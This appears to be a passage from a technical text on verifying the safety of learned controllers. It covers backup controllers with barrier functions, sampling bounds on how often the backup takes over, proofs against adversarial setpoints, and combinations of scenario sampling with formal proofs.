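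Suppose a learned controller runs a ten-variable machine in discrete time, and engineers have a linear backup controller with a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx. They have proved that the backup keeps V at or below 1 for every disturbance w with √V(w) ≤ 0.05, and all the unsafe states lie outside the set V ≤ 1. If the dynamics are nearly linear in this set, the proof can use matrix algebra and a bound on the nonlinear part, so it is feasible in ten dimensions.

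At each step, a switch computes the state F(x, u) that the learned controller's input u would produce without a disturbance. By the triangle inequality,

√V(F(x, u) + w) ≤ √V(F(x, u)) + 0.05.

The switch therefore accepts u if √V(F(x, u)) ≤ 0.95, and otherwise uses the backup. Either way V stays at or below 1 after the step, so a machine that starts in the set never leaves it. This holds for any learned controller, including a network of any size.

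Sampling then bounds how often the backup takes over, which is a matter of convenience rather than safety. If the switch rejects the learned input at no more than 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the visited states, and the controller acts ten times a second, the backup takes over at most 4.7 times an hour on average. Reducing this to once in 100 hours requires a rejection rate of at most ε = 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which takes about 75 million samples without a rejection to establish. One machine could check that many in little more than a minute. If the sampler does not match real operation, the operator will see this in the number of takeovers, without an accident. The safety claim still depends on the sensors, the switch and the disturbance limit, so these need the strictest evidence.

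If a pumping station receives its pressure setting over a network, an intruder can send any sequence of settings, so testing random settings is a poor way to measure the danger. Engineers can limit the settings that the controller accepts, then prove the barrier condition for every state and every permitted setting. This adds one variable to the proof, which may be practical if the station's model is small.

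The proof protects only against the attacks it includes. It would not cover a false sensor reading or a tampered processor, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. If the full proof would take too many resources, the station can use a mechanical relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure whatever the software does. Engineers then need to show that the valve, a much simpler device, is safe. Random testing remains useful for finding faults, but finding none should not count as evidence of security.

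### Combining samples and proofs

The simplest way to combine sampling and proof, which LLM2Cert uses, is to reject bad candidates by sampling before running a solver. With 5,000 uniform samples, a test rejects a candidate that fails on 0.1 per cent of states more than 99 per cent of the time. It rejects one that fails on 0.001 per cent only about 5 per cent of the time, so the solver still has to find the rare failures, which is the hardest part. Sampling first still saves time, because it takes a fraction of a second and a solver can take hours on each candidate.

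Alamo and colleagues give an algorithm that proposes a design, tests it on fresh samples, and, if it fails, corrects it and tests it again on a new, slightly larger set. The sets have to grow because each round is another chance for a bad design to pass by luck. One can, for example, allot round k a share 6/(π²k²) of β, since these shares add up to 1. At ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁹, the first round then needs about 21,200 samples, the tenth 25,800 and the hundredth 30,400. The procedure can also allow a few failures in each test, which is useful when no design satisfies every case. The final design has only a scenario guarantee, but it would be a good candidate for a proof.

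In a more ambitious combination, engineers prove safety for a low-dimensional core and sample the rest. Suppose a vehicle model has ten variables. The vehicle is safe as long as its height, speed and tilt obey a barrier condition, and the other seven variables affect these three only through a force w. Engineers can prove the condition in three dimensions for every force with |w| ≤ W, then simulate or record the full system to estimate how often the force exceeds W. This resembles decomposition, except that samples replace the proofs for the remaining subsystems.

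If the force stays within W in 46,000 independent runs, the chance that it exceeds W in a new run is at most 10⁻⁴, with 99 per cent confidence. The proof shows that the chance of an accident is no higher. Engineers would have obtained the same bound by counting accidents in those runs, so the proof has not improved it. Still, the proof lets them use the runs to see how close the force came to its limit, which a count of zero accidents would not show. The proof also covers every combination of the three core variables, including ones that the runs never reached, as long as the force stays within W there. And a monitor can measure the force during operation and activate a backup as soon as it approaches W, before the vehicle is in danger.

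Dalrymple and colleagues propose reducing what has to be proved by letting a system act only for a limited time before a new check, with a safe shutdown if the check fails. The verifier then has to cover only what can happen from the present state within that time, which may be a tiny part of a high-dimensional space. But the proof has to finish before the time runs out, and the shutdown has to be safe from every state the system might be in at that point.
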